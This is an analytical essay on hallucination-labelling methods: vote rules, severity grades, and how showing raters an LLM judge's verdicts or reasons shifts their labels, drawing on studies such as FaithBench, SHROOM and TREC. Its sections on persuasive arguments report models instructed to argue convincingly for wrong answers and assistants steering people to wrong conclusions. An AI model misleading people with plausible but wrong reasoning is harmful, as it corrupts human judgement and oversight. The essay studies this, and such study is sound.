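Maynez and colleagues' set of BBC summaries, one of the datasets on which the two collections match, shows how the vote rule changes the hallucination rate. Their unanimous rule gave rates of 73% to 79%. *TRUE* instead takes a majority of the raters' yes/no decisions, which gives a rate of 89.8%. The change of rule raises the rate by 11 to 17 points for the same texts and annotations.

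When annotators label types of error, someone also has to decide which types make a summary inconsistent. Annotators sorted errors into types in the Polytope dataset, and Laban and colleagues counted a summary as inconsistent if it had any of five "accuracy" errors. Only 6.6% of the summaries counted as consistent. Tang and colleagues later reclassified summaries with additions, omissions or duplications as consistent, arguing that these types are unrelated to factual consistency. That is clearly right for omissions, since a summary that leaves something out hasn't made anything up, but it is less obvious for additions.

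While removing duplicates from their nine datasets, Tang and colleagues also found 100 summaries that had opposite labels in two datasets. In 98 cases, the conflict was between Maynez's data, labeled by trained raters, and FRANK, labeled by crowd workers. The two datasets also used different error categories and vote rules, so the conflicts can't be attributed to any one of these differences. Tang and colleagues corrected the labels by hand.

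Automatic labels also depend on a hidden cutoff. To test hallucination detectors, several teams label answers using ROUGE-L, the measure of shared wording. According to Valjakka and colleagues, Qiu and Miikkulainen accept answers that score above 0.3, Yin and colleagues accept those that score at least 0.5, and Chen and colleagues accept those that score above 0.5. Suppose the reference answer is "Paris" and a model replies "It is Paris". One of the reply's three words matches, and the whole reference is covered, so the usual formula gives 2 × (1/3 × 1) / (1/3 + 1) = 0.5. The reply passes the first two rules but is labeled hallucinated under the third. "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.29 and fails all three.

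### One bad sentence condemns the summary

QAGS-C is a set of 235 summaries of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Three raters marked each sentence of each summary as consistent with the article or not. *TRUE* takes a majority vote for each sentence and then labels the whole summary inconsistent if any sentence is. Under this rule, 51.9% of the summaries count as hallucinated.

The order of these steps can change the label. In this made-up case, each rater objects to a different sentence.

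| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Whole summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | Flag | | | Flag |
| Rater B | | Flag | | Flag |
| Rater C | | | Flag | Flag |
| Majority | Sound | Sound | Sound | Hallucinated |

The QAGS-C rule passes this summary because no sentence has two flags. If the raters had given one label to the whole summary, all of them would have flagged it, and they would have appeared to agree perfectly even though they disagree about every sentence.

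Voting on each sentence first protects long summaries from stray flags. Suppose three independent raters each flag 10% of sound sentences. A majority vote then flags 2.8% of sound sentences, so about 8% of sound three-sentence summaries fail. If one flag were enough to fail a sentence, 61% of those summaries would fail.

Both cuts matter here because the raters often disagreed. Tang and colleagues list a kappa of 0.51 for this dataset, and only 0.34 for its companion set of BBC summaries. *HaRiM+* avoids both cuts on the same data by turning each "yes" into 1 and each "no" into 0 and taking the average. If a three-sentence summary has one sentence that all three raters reject, and the average covers all nine answers, the summary scores 0.67 instead of failing outright. (People who later re-judged disputed SummEval and QAGS-C labels for *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* mostly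 chose "hallucination".)

### FaithBench and its middle grades

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) kept the middle grades in its published results, so readers can see the effect of each cutoff. Its 11 annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked suspect spans in 750 summaries that ten language models had written from 75 passages. The labels fit the Eiffel Tower summary fairly well.

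| Label | Meaning | Likely example |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Clearly a hallucination, but true or sensible enough for a reader to accept | "completed in 1889" |
| Questionable | People may differ over whether it is a hallucination | "expects to reopen" |
| Unwanted | Clearly a hallucination, and not benign | "closed on Tuesday" |

A summary with no marked spans is labeled "consistent". Any other summary gets the worst label that any annotator gave to any of its spans ("unwanted" is the worst, then "questionable", then "benign"). Two or three people read each summary, so one person's objection to one phrase can decide the label.

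The annotators first worked alone and then discussed their disagreements, and they were encouraged to keep their labels if they were confident. Agreement in the first round was sometimes as low as zero, and the discussion raised it considerably. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.749 for "consistent" against "unwanted". It fell to 0.679 when "benign" was a separate category, and to 0.582 when "questionable" was separate and "benign" counted as consistent, so the specialists found it hardest to agree about which cases were questionable.

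Bao and colleagues chose difficult summaries. They ran five automatic detectors on each summary and treated it as challenging if the detectors disagreed. They kept passages for which at least seven of the ten summaries were challenging. This saved the annotators from labelling obvious cases, but the rates below therefore don't show how often these models, all from 2024 or earlier, hallucinate in ordinary use.

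| | Unwanted only | Plus questionable | Plus benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0% | 53.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.0% | 53.3% | 61.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.0% | 61.3% | 82.7% |
| All ten models | 56.5% | 66.8% | 76.7% |

The overall rate rises by 20 points from the narrowest cut to the widest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet moves most in the ranking, from joint third to seventh, because the worst problem in 21% of its summaries was a benign hallucination. GPT-4o leads GPT-3.5-Turbo under the narrow cut, ties with it under the middle one and trails it under the widest. But with 75 summaries per model, those leads amount to three or four summaries, so the order of these two could easily be chance.

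The severity scale mixes doubt about whether something is a hallucination ("questionable") with whether a hallucination does any harm ("benign"). To count every clear hallucination, harmless or not, someone would need to include the unwanted and benign cases and leave out the questionable ones. This requires the annotations of individual spans, because the pooled labels mark a summary with one benign span and one questionable span only as questionable.

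The selection method also affects the detectors' scores. Most scored close to 50% balanced accuracy, which is what guessing would achieve, and the best reached 62%. When five detectors disagree about a summary, at least one of them must be wrong, whatever the annotators decide, so the selection method was partly responsible for poor scores among the detectors used to choose the cases. Bao and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for ordinary samples.

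### SHROOM and the split vote

Most of the datasets above reduce the votes to one label. Mickus, Zosa and colleagues (2024) published the votes as well in *SemEval-2024 Task 6*. Their dataset, SHROOM, has 4,000 outputs from systems that translate, paraphrase or define words. Five people recruited online judged each output against its reference text. The majority answer became the official label, and the data include the share of raters who flagged each output.

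The raters split three to two on 29% to 32% of the outputs, depending on the part of the dataset. For those outputs, the label would be reversed if one rater in the majority changed their vote. A rule requiring two flags would therefore give a hallucination rate about 30 percentage points higher than a rule requiring four. The majority rule gives a rate of about 41% on one test set and 37% on the other.

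Mickus and colleagues take the split votes as a sign that hallucination is a matter of degree, but carelessness could produce the same pattern. If every output had a clear answer and each rater independently got it wrong 22% of the time, five raters would split three to two on 29% of outputs. Mickus and colleagues acknowledge that a larger group of raters might have shown more consensus.

There is some evidence that the raters were not careless. The organisers reviewed 200 answers from ten raters, including the five fastest, and could reconstruct a sensible reason for each answer. The test is lenient, since people can often find a reason for a wrong answer, but it suggests that raters were not clicking at random.

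The dispute over "cigarette" is a better argument because we can identify its cause. People can read the word broadly or narrowly, and neither reading is a mistake. Fifty more raters would give a better estimate of how many people read it each way, but they wouldn't show which label is correct. A guideline could settle the question by defining the word, but the label would then depend on the definition chosen.

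Split votes also limit what a detector can achieve. The best systems in the competition matched the majority label on 84.7% of outputs in one test set and 81.3% in the other. Mickus and colleagues point out that a system would do about as well if it got the clear cases right and guessed at random on the remaining 30%, because it would get about half of those wrong, or 15% of all outputs.

The organisers also used a rank correlation to compare each system's stated probability of hallucination with the share of raters who had flagged the output. The Skoltech team came 32nd in one test, with an accuracy of 68.4%, slightly worse than the organisers' simple baseline. But its correlation was 0.674, compared with 0.403 for the baseline and 0.664 for the team in 14th place. The most likely explanation is that Skoltech's system ranked the outputs fairly well but used a poor cutoff for labelling them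 as hallucinations, which the yes/no score alone would not have shown.

### Publishing votes when users need a decision

Publishing the share of raters who flag each output lets readers apply their own rule. The average of these shares also gives a rate that doesn't depend on how many flags the rule requires. In the three-rater example, this average is 16% however many raters take part and however many mistakes they have in common. It still includes the raters' false alarms, so it isn't the true rate.

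Mu-SHROOM, the later task in the series, also gives the share of raters who flagged each token. The threshold matters at least as much there, since in Liu and colleagues' comparison, requiring unanimity removed 85% of the tokens that half the raters had flagged.

The share of five raters who flag an output is a rough measurement, though. Three flags out of five are compatible with anything from 15% to 95% of similar raters flagging the output. The share also doesn't show whether the raters disagreed because a word has two meanings or because two of them overlooked an error. Publishing each rater's answers with a short reason would be more useful than publishing the share alone.

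One argument for yes/no labels is that users need a decision. A hospital has to either send a summary to the doctor or hold it back, and a hallucination score of 60% doesn't settle which on its own. *TRUE* defends yes/no labels partly for this reason, since practical systems often have to filter out unfaithful text. Yes/no labels also make it easier to combine datasets.

But the need for a decision doesn't mean that the dataset's authors should make it for everyone. If blocking a sound output costs c and letting a hallucination through costs m, it pays to block an output when the chance that it is hallucinated exceeds

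c / (c + m)

If missing a hallucination is nine times as bad as needlessly blocking an output, the user should block any output with more than a 10% chance of being hallucinated. In the first table of this section, an output with one flag out of three has an 8% chance, so the user should let it through and block outputs with two or more flags. If a miss is 19 times as bad, the threshold falls to 5% and one flag is enough to block. Someone who mistook the share of flags for the chance of a hallucination would read one flag out of three as a 33% chance and block the output in both cases.

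To make this calculation, a user needs the votes and an estimate of the raters' hit and false-alarm rates, which seeded controls can provide. For the cigarette item, someone must also decide what the word covers.

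## Showing raters a model's verdict, reasons or evidence

Having several people judge every output is slow and expensive, so some teams help raters with an LLM judge. A rater may see the judge's verdict, its reasons, the evidence it found, or its confidence score. Each can mislead raters in a different way.

Suppose an LLM judge checks the claim that the Eiffel Tower closed "because of a strike over pay" and wrongly concludes that the source doesn't support it.

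| Kind of help | What the rater sees |
|---|---|
| Evidence | "Staff at the Eiffel Tower walked out on Monday in a dispute over pay" |
| Verdict | "Hallucinated" |
| Reasons | "The source mentions only a walkout, which may have been informal. It never confirms a strike." |
| Confidence | "80%" |

A rater who sees only the evidence will probably pass the claim, since staff who walk out over pay are on strike. A rater who also reads the model's reasons may start to doubt this, though they might never have thought of the distinction themselves. The verdict and the confidence figure give the rater nothing to check, so the rater can only decide how much to trust them.

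Over-reliance means that raters do worse with a model's help than without it on cases where the model is wrong. Measuring it requires a comparison group of raters who work without the model, because a rater who agrees with a wrong verdict might have made the same mistake alone.

### Google DeepMind's experiments

The most detailed comparison of these displays is *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind. It used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Raters judged whether each sentence was factually accurate and could search the web. Three people trained in fact-checking had already labelled each sentence "accurate" or "inaccurate" by majority vote.

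The raters in the experiments came from Prolific and had more options than that. Jain and colleagues counted "Unsupported", "Disputed" and "Doesn't require attribution" as "inaccurate", and scored "Can't confidently assess" as a mistake. (According to the paper's appendix, "Doesn't require attribution" was instead always scored as a mistake.) So a rater who answered "Unsupported" because they couldn't find a source was marked wrong if the sentence was true and right if it was false. Giving raters evidence could therefore raise their accuracy just because they gave up less often.

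The model that helped the raters was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for fact-checking. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotes, gives reasons for each claim and ends with a verdict. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. They used the share of runs with that verdict as the model's confidence.

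The model was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual unaided raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right on only 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of unaided raters. Jain and colleagues wanted to know whether the model could still help people where people did better.

The study split a new set of raters into ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked without help, and eight saw different parts of the model's output. The tenth saw a "debate": two full outputs side by side, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. The instructions warned raters several times that the help could be misleading.

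This table gives the accuracy of individual raters on the 280 sentences.

| Display | All 280 | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasons and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The paper doesn't state the 45%, but it follows from the other two figures in the row and the model's accuracy of 60.5%.)

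Evidence alone was the only display that significantly improved overall accuracy. It raised accuracy when the model was right, and when the model was wrong, the small difference from unaided raters could easily be due to chance. Reasons with verdicts raised accuracy most when the model was right, but lowered it so much when the model was wrong that the overall gain was not significant.

A bare verdict also helped when the model was right. When the model was wrong, raters who saw the verdict did somewhat worse than unaided raters. The difference was not significant, but a real harm is quite possible. Reasons without a verdict had much the same effect. Adding the confidence figure to the verdict made the harm significant, and the published odds suggest a drop of roughly nine points. This is surprising because the figure was fairly well calibrated and never exceeded about 62% on these sentences,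 so raters were following verdicts they could see were uncertain.

Neither the debate nor search results without selected quotes helped or hurt raters. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored both. The debate was twice as long as any other display, and the model had not been trained to argue both sides.

#### When a verdict with reasons is worth the risk

Compared with evidence alone, adding reasons and verdicts gained 6.7 points when the model was right and lost about 19 when it was wrong. If a is the share of cases on which the model is right, the fuller display is better when

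6.7a > 19(1 − a)

or when a is above about 74%. On the 280 hard sentences the share was 60.5%, so evidence alone did better. The calculation assumes that the gain and the loss stay the same on easier cases, which may not be true. But Jain and colleagues did find that some fuller displays beat evidence alone on sentences where the model was more confident.

Paying raters for accuracy did not eliminate their over-reliance on the model. In another test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their labels right. With this bonus, unaided raters' accuracy on the sentences that the model got wrong was 67.1%, compared with 61.4% without it. Raters who were offered the same bonus but saw the model's verdicts and reasons still did much worse on those sentences than the unaided raters, so their over-reliance was probably not due only to a lack of effort.

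Raters also took longer per sentence with every kind of help than with none, and longest with search results alone.

#### Practised raters

Jain and colleagues later reran four of the conditions with the same pool of raters, who had more practice by then. Unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on all the sentences, and from 67.3% to 74.1% on the 280 hard ones. Showing raters evidence no longer detectably improved their accuracy. The fullest display, with evidence, reasons, verdicts and confidence, lowered accuracy on the hard sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

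Jain and colleagues conclude that people need less help as they improve. That is plausible, but the original benefit of showing evidence may also have been partly luck. Evidence was one of nine displays compared with a single unaided group, and its p-value of 0.023 would not be significant after a standard correction for nine comparisons. The later wave had far more raters in each condition, about 470 on average, and showed no such benefit.

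The paper's best result has a similar problem. When the model labelled the sentences it was confident about and people with evidence labelled the other 280, overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when unaided people labelled those 280. But the people with evidence could include some who had taken part in earlier rounds, while the unaided labels came from the first wave. When both groups came from the pool that included earlier participants, the figures were 90.5% and 90.3%, so most of the two-point gain may have come from practice.

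### Explanations that are convincingly wrong

An earlier experiment, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), found the same trade-off with a different model and different claims. It used 200 claims, half of them true, that people had written from Wikipedia to fool other people. Eighty participants, 16 in each of five conditions, judged 20 claims each. ChatGPT wrote the explanations after reading ten retrieved Wikipedia passages. Each explanation included a verdict, which was right for 78% of the claims.

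| Participants saw | All claims | Explanation right | Explanation wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | |
| The ten passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| The explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |

(The two middle columns divide the same claims in every row by whether ChatGPT's explanation reached the right verdict.)

Participants were almost as accurate overall with explanations as with passages, and explanations took them well under half the time. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than chance. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others, so they don't seem to have noticed the errors. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the topic and trusted ChatGPT.

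The 35% is rough because it comes from only about 70 judgements, but it fits the DeepMind result closely. By the same calculation as before, explanations beat passages when the model is right more than about 70% of the time, compared with 74% in DeepMind's data. ChatGPT was right on 78% of claims, so explanations should have come out slightly ahead, and they did.

Si and colleagues also tried giving participants arguments for both sides. One true claim was that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet had more than 13 moons. ChatGPT argued against it by counting proposed missions as visits and treating 14 moons as a contradiction of "more than 13". Seeing a weak argument like this next to a good one might help readers realise that the model can defend anything. Showing both sides reduced over-reliance, as did showing an explanation together with the passages, but neither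 made participants more accurate than the passages alone.

#### When reasons helped people catch errors

Showing people a model's reasons doesn't always make them worse at catching its mistakes. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested several displays on questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. The AI's answers were right about 60% of the time, judging from the published figures.

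| Participants saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Predicted probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| An LLM's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The LLM's explanations were best in every column. These figures compare the displays with each other, not with people working alone, so they don't rule out over-reliance as defined here, but they show that giving reasons can be safer than giving only an answer.

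This may be because an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check the reasoning, whereas Si's participants could check the explanation against the passages only if they were in the group that saw both. A source-grounded judgement is like the LSAT because the rater has the document. But having something to check against is not enough, since DeepMind's raters saw quotes alongside the reasons and could search the web, and they still over-relied on the model. None of these experiments tested the effect of reasons on people comparing a summary with its source.

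Other recent results are less encouraging. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people follow an AI's predictions more often, but their reliance on wrong predictions grew at least as much as their reliance on right ones. Their decisions were no more accurate on average, and took longer when the explanations were persuasive.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people GPT-5 mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The questions covered general knowledge, facts, long documents and detecting deception. On 122 items where the model's confidence was low, human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. Human accuracy rose 17.4 points on items the model got right and 5.3 points on items it got wrong, though the smaller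 gain could be due to chance.

Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but it doesn't meet the definition used here, because people did no worse with help than without it on the items the model got wrong. They did tend to fix on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct, so a team that shows raters two possible labels with reasons should randomise the order.

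#### Arguments written to persuade

In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) took 500 commonsense questions, chose a wrong answer to each that was only slightly worse than the right one, and told models to argue that it was "definitely correct". Crowd workers rated how convincing the wrong answer was from 1 to 5, before and after reading the argument.

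| Model that wrote the argument | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.96 | 3.53 |
| Claude | 3.66 | 3.72 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.74 | 3.84 |

All three increases were statistically significant, but only GPT-4's was large. The "before" ratings differ by up to 0.78, which is more than any argument changed them, though they should have been about the same because nobody had read an argument yet. Perhaps the groups of crowd workers used the scale differently. A higher rating also doesn't mean that people would have chosen the wrong answer.

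The paper's examples are more useful for hallucination work than its ratings. In one, the first statement describes two young boys in shorts and sandals throwing pebbles into a body of water from a dirt path. The second says only that two boys are throwing pebbles into a body of water. The first clearly supports the second, but GPT-4 had to argue for "neutral", which corresponds to "not stated". It said the second statement was accurate but not comprehensive, since it left out the clothes and the path. A rater who accepted this argument would be checking whether the claim repeats everything in the source instead of whether the source supports the claim, and would flag almost every good summary.

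An automatic check with GPT-4 Turbo found this kind of reframing in more than 90% of the arguments on such pairs. For commonsense questions, the models more often presented selected evidence or compared the wrong answer favourably with the alternatives. Ajwani and colleagues tested people only on the commonsense questions, so it isn't known how many would have been convinced by the pebbles argument.

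An LLM's arguments can change people's ratings even on everyday matters that they need no help to judge. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of how plausible 200 answers to commonsense questions were. Ratings rose when an LLM argued for the answer and fell when it argued against it.

An LLM judge in a labelling project is not normally told to persuade anyone, but its explanations may sway raters almost as much as if it were. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested models that judge answers about images and found that ordinary plausible explanations shifted the average judgement about as much as deliberate persuasion did. Whether the same holds for human raters is an open question.

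#### Learning when to distrust the model

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn over time that a model is unreliable. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. The assistant always argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others.

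When participants found out the correct answer after each conversation, they learned to tell the assistants apart, relying on the helpful one 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the unhelpful assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%. Jones and colleagues conclude that without feedback the assistant's record made no difference.

These were conversations, which persuaded people far more than one-line hints did, so a label on a screen may have less influence. The finding about feedback still matters for labelling because raters rarely learn which of their labels were right. A team could include some outputs that the judge got wrong and tell raters the correct label afterwards. None of the hallucination studies described here has tried this.

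### Seeing only a label: the TREC study

Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, provide the largest set of source-grounded labels of this kind. TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, runs yearly competitions for search systems. For this one, 45 systems wrote answers with citations, and judges trained by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology compared each sentence with the first passage it cited. They chose between three labels:

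- full support, if the passage supports everything in the sentence;
- partial support, if it supports only some of the sentence;
- no support, if it supports none of it.

GPT-4o labelled the same pairs without giving reasons. The human judges worked from scratch on 22 topics and could see GPT-4o's label on another 14. Human and model labels matched exactly on 56% of the 6,742 pairs judged from scratch and 72% of the 4,165 pairs judged with GPT-4o's label visible. The published shares imply kappas, which correct for chance agreement, of about 0.33 and 0.57.

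The two conditions used different topics, so some of the increase may be because the second set was easier to agree on. But GPT-4o, which saw no human labels in either condition, assigned its three labels in similar proportions in both. The two sets of topics may therefore have been fairly alike, in which case the change of topics may not explain the whole increase.

The disagreements also changed in a way that fits people deferring to the label in borderline cases. Pairs that GPT-4o rated partly supported and people rated unsupported fell from 15.1% of the total to about 8.5% when people saw the label. Pairs that GPT-4o rated fully supported and people rated unsupported did not become rarer, at 5.9% without the label and 6.3% with it. Judges who saw the label apparently still overruled it when they thought it was badly wrong.

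#### Where "partial support" falls

As with other graded labels, the rate depends on whether the middle grade counts as flagged. This table shows the share of pairs that would be flagged under each rule.

| Rule | Humans, from scratch | GPT-4o, same pairs | Humans, label visible | GPT-4o, same pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag "no support" only | 34.7% | 18.0% | 30.7% | 19.0% |
| Flag "no" and "partial support" | 59.2% | 53.9% | 56.5% | 50.9% |

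Under the narrow rule, people working from scratch flagged nearly twice as many pairs as GPT-4o. Under the wide rule, the two rates were only about five points apart. A rule against any unsupported content would require the wide version, because a partly supported sentence has something in it that the passage lacks. (Neither is a hallucination rate for the whole answer, since a later citation might support the sentence.)

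When people could see GPT-4o's label, the gap under the narrow rule shrank from 16.7 points to 11.7, but under the wide rule it hardly changed, from 5.3 to 5.6. Exact agreement was 16 points higher when the label was visible, yet a researcher using the wide rule would see no sign of the label's influence in the overall rates.

#### The re-check of 537 disagreements

Thakur and colleagues took 537 cases where people and GPT-4o disagreed, about 15 per topic, and had another person label them from scratch to find out who was right.

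| | Matched GPT-4o | Matched the original judge |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 51% | 31% |
| Label visible | 52% | 37% |

Thakur and colleagues take this as a sign that LLM judges can be a reliable alternative to people, but the evidence is fairly weak because it depends on one person. That judge gave "full support" to half of the pairs, whereas the original judges had given "no support" to 47% of them and GPT-4o had given "partial support" to about half. The new judge may just have been more lenient than the others. Another LLM, Llama 3.1 405B, also agreed with GPT-4o, but the two models may make the same mistakes.

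The sample also leaves out every pair on which the original judge and GPT-4o agreed. If a judge saw a wrong GPT-4o label and copied it, the pair counted as an agreement and was not re-checked. The re-check therefore can't measure over-reliance in the condition where it was most likely.

Thakur and colleagues traced some of the human errors to judges who sometimes missed supporting text in the middle or at the end of a passage and answered "no support". In one case, a judge found no support for a sentence saying that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the cited passage gave both ages. This is some evidence for the earlier conjecture that incomplete searches cause false alarms. Judges also gave "full support" to sentences that the passage didn't support, perhaps because they relied on memory.

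GPT-4o made different errors. It sometimes missed a detail at the end of a sentence, treated police and security specialists as the same, or gave "partial support" when only the general theme matched. Highlighting the relevant text for raters, but hiding the model's label, might prevent the most common human error without passing on the model's errors, but Thakur and colleagues did not test this.

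### Which way the errors go

Most of these experiments report only accuracy. To know how a display changes a hallucination rate, we also need to know whether it leads raters to flag more or less. Jain and colleagues, for example, don't separate false sentences that raters passed from true ones they flagged.

*Closing the Loop* (Bertaglia, Huber and colleagues, 2023) reports how often people flagged items, though they were looking for sponsored Instagram posts rather than hallucinations. Eleven volunteers labelled 200 posts as sponsored or not. Some saw key phrases and short reasons from GPT-3.5 Turbo, without an explicit verdict. Volunteers labelled 54.6% of posts as sponsored without the reasons and 59.8% with them, and agreement between the majority label and the model's prediction rose from 85.5% to 90.5%.

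The researchers had told the model to favour "sponsored" when it was unsure, so it makes sense that its reasons led people to flag more. But seven people worked without the reasons and eight with them, and only four were in both groups, so some of the increase may come from differences between the groups. Those four flagged only slightly more with the reasons (54.5% compared with 53.1%), while their agreement with the model rose from 78.5% to 87.0%. This suggests they changed a fair number of labels, but that the changes mostly cancelled out. Nobody knows whether the labels made with the reasons were more accurate, and Bertaglia and colleagues warn that people can agree with each other and still be wrong.

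To see how that can happen, suppose the raters from the voting example, who flag 70% of hallucinated outputs and 10% of sound ones, label 1,000 outputs, 100 of them hallucinated. An LLM judge flags 80% of the hallucinated outputs and 20% of the sound ones, and its mistakes are independent of the raters' mistakes. The raters now see its verdict and adopt it on a random half of the outputs.

| | Without the verdict | With the verdict |
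|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the judge | 73% | 86% |
| Kappa between two raters | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Correct labels | 88% | 84% |
| Measured hallucination rate | 16% | 21% |

Both measures of agreement improve, but the labels get worse and the measured rate moves further from the true 10%. With a more cautious judge, which flagged 60% of hallucinated outputs and 2% of sound ones, the same copying would lower the measured rate to 12% and raise the share of correct labels to 91%. In this example, the verdict moves the raters towards the judge's threshold, whether or not that threshold is good. The TREC judges may also have moved towards GPT-4o's threshold under the narrow rule, since GPT-4o gave "no support" less often than they did.

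The experiments so far suggest these effects for each kind of display.

| Display | When the model is right | When the model is wrong | Effect on flagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence only | Helps, but no clear gain for practised raters | No clear harm | Not reported |
| Verdict only | Helps | Harm possible but not established | Fewer "no support" labels in TREC, with different topics |
| Verdict with confidence | Helps | Hurts | Not reported |
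| Verdict with reasons | Helps most | Hurt in both fact-checking studies | Not reported |
| Reasons without a stated verdict | Helps | Harm possible but not established | Somewhat more flags for sponsored posts |

If a team wants a model's help, showing raters only evidence seems safest, particularly when the raters are new or the cases are hard for the model. If the team also wants to show a verdict or reasons, it can ask raters for a label first. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which deciding before seeing the AI's advice reduced over-reliance. Keeping the labels from before and after the display also lets the team count how many changed and in which direction, and seeded controls can show how many of those changes were mistakes. Asking for a label first also makes sense when adjudicators will see a model's explanations while settling disputed labels.

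## Re-judging disputed labels with model explanations in view

Researchers sometimes use language models to look for wrong labels in a published benchmark. The procedure has four steps:

1. One or more models label every output again.
2. The researchers compare the new labels with the benchmark's and collect the conflicts.
3. Adjudicators, people who settle cases on which earlier labels disagree, review the conflicts.
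4. The researchers replace the old labels with the adjudicators' and recalculate the hallucination rate and the models' scores.

Reviewing only the cases where models disagree with the benchmark's labels saves a lot of reading. But if the models and the benchmark make the same mistake, nobody reviews it. And if a single model picks out the disagreements, its score can't fall, because people review only the cases that counted against it.

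### Two models and two adjudicators

In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues re-judged disputed labels in QAGS-C and SummEval with model explanations in view. They gave all 235 QAGS-C summaries and all 1,600 SummEval summaries to GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the prompt, they defined hallucination as information that the article does not support, and asked for a reason and the exact words at fault, or "none" if there weren't any. They counted a summary as flagged if the model quoted any words.

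Both models agreed with the benchmark's label on 194 of the QAGS-C summaries and 1,358 of the SummEval ones, leaving 41 and 242 conflicts. Two of the paper's authors separately reviewed all 41 QAGS-C conflicts and the first 100 from SummEval. Each could see the benchmark's label and both models' reasons and spans. They had no guidelines beyond the models' prompt and relied on their own definitions of hallucination. They agreed with each other on 36 of the 41 QAGS-C cases and 83 of the 100 SummEval cases. If each reviewer flagged hallucinations at about the rate found in the final labels, kappa was about 0.57 on both datasets.

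The two adjudicators then discussed their disagreements. If they still couldn't agree, the final label was the majority of their own two labels, the two models' labels and the benchmark's label. The adjudicators' labels cancelled out, so the majority of the other three decided the case. For example, if both models had flagged a summary that the benchmark passed, the final label matched the models'. Atasoy and colleagues don't report how many cases this vote settled.

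The final label was "hallucinated" for 34 of the 41 QAGS-C conflicts (82.9%) and 73 of the 100 from SummEval. Atasoy and colleagues see this as "a general tendency to favor hallucination labels when there is any indication of inconsistency".

### Whether raters flag any apparent inconsistency

According to the counts in the paper, the benchmark's own label before adjudication was already "hallucinated" for 24 of the 41 QAGS-C conflicts (58.5%) and 39 of the 100 SummEval conflicts. The adjudicators raised the share by 24 points for QAGS-C, to 82.9%, and by 34 points for SummEval.

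Three labels can conflict only if at least one of them is "hallucinated", so every conflict had some indication of inconsistency. Adjudicators who flagged at any indication would have flagged all 141 cases, but these two passed 34, and which ones they passed depended on who had originally labeled the case "hallucinated".

| Who had flagged the summary | Adjudicators also flagged it, QAGS-C | Adjudicators also flagged it, SummEval |
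|---|---|---|
| Both models, but not the benchmark | 9 of 10 | 34 of 34 |
| The benchmark and one model | 13 of 13 | 9 of 10 |
| One model only | 7 of 7 | 22 of 27 |
| The benchmark only | 5 of 11 | 8 of 29 |

When one model alone flagged a summary, the adjudicators upheld the flag in 29 of 34 cases. When one model alone passed a summary, they upheld that verdict in only 1 of 23 cases (0 of 13 for QAGS-C and 1 of 10 for SummEval). But they rejected 27 of the 40 flags that came only from the benchmark, which came with no reason or span. So they usually flagged a summary when a model had pointed to an inconsistency, but not when only the benchmark had flagged it.

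### Missed errors or persuasive reasons

The 29 upheld flags have two obvious explanations. The models may have found real errors that the original raters missed, and the span may have shown the adjudicators where to look. Or the models' reasons may have persuaded the adjudicators to flag summaries that they should have passed. Atasoy and colleagues favour the first explanation and suggest that models catch subtle inconsistencies that people overlook, but they acknowledge that seeing reasons and spans can influence adjudicators.

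The share of flags upheld can't settle this. Let g be the share of the models' flags that are right, a the share of right flags that adjudicators accept, and b the share of wrong flags that they accept. Then

share upheld = g × a + (1 − g) × b

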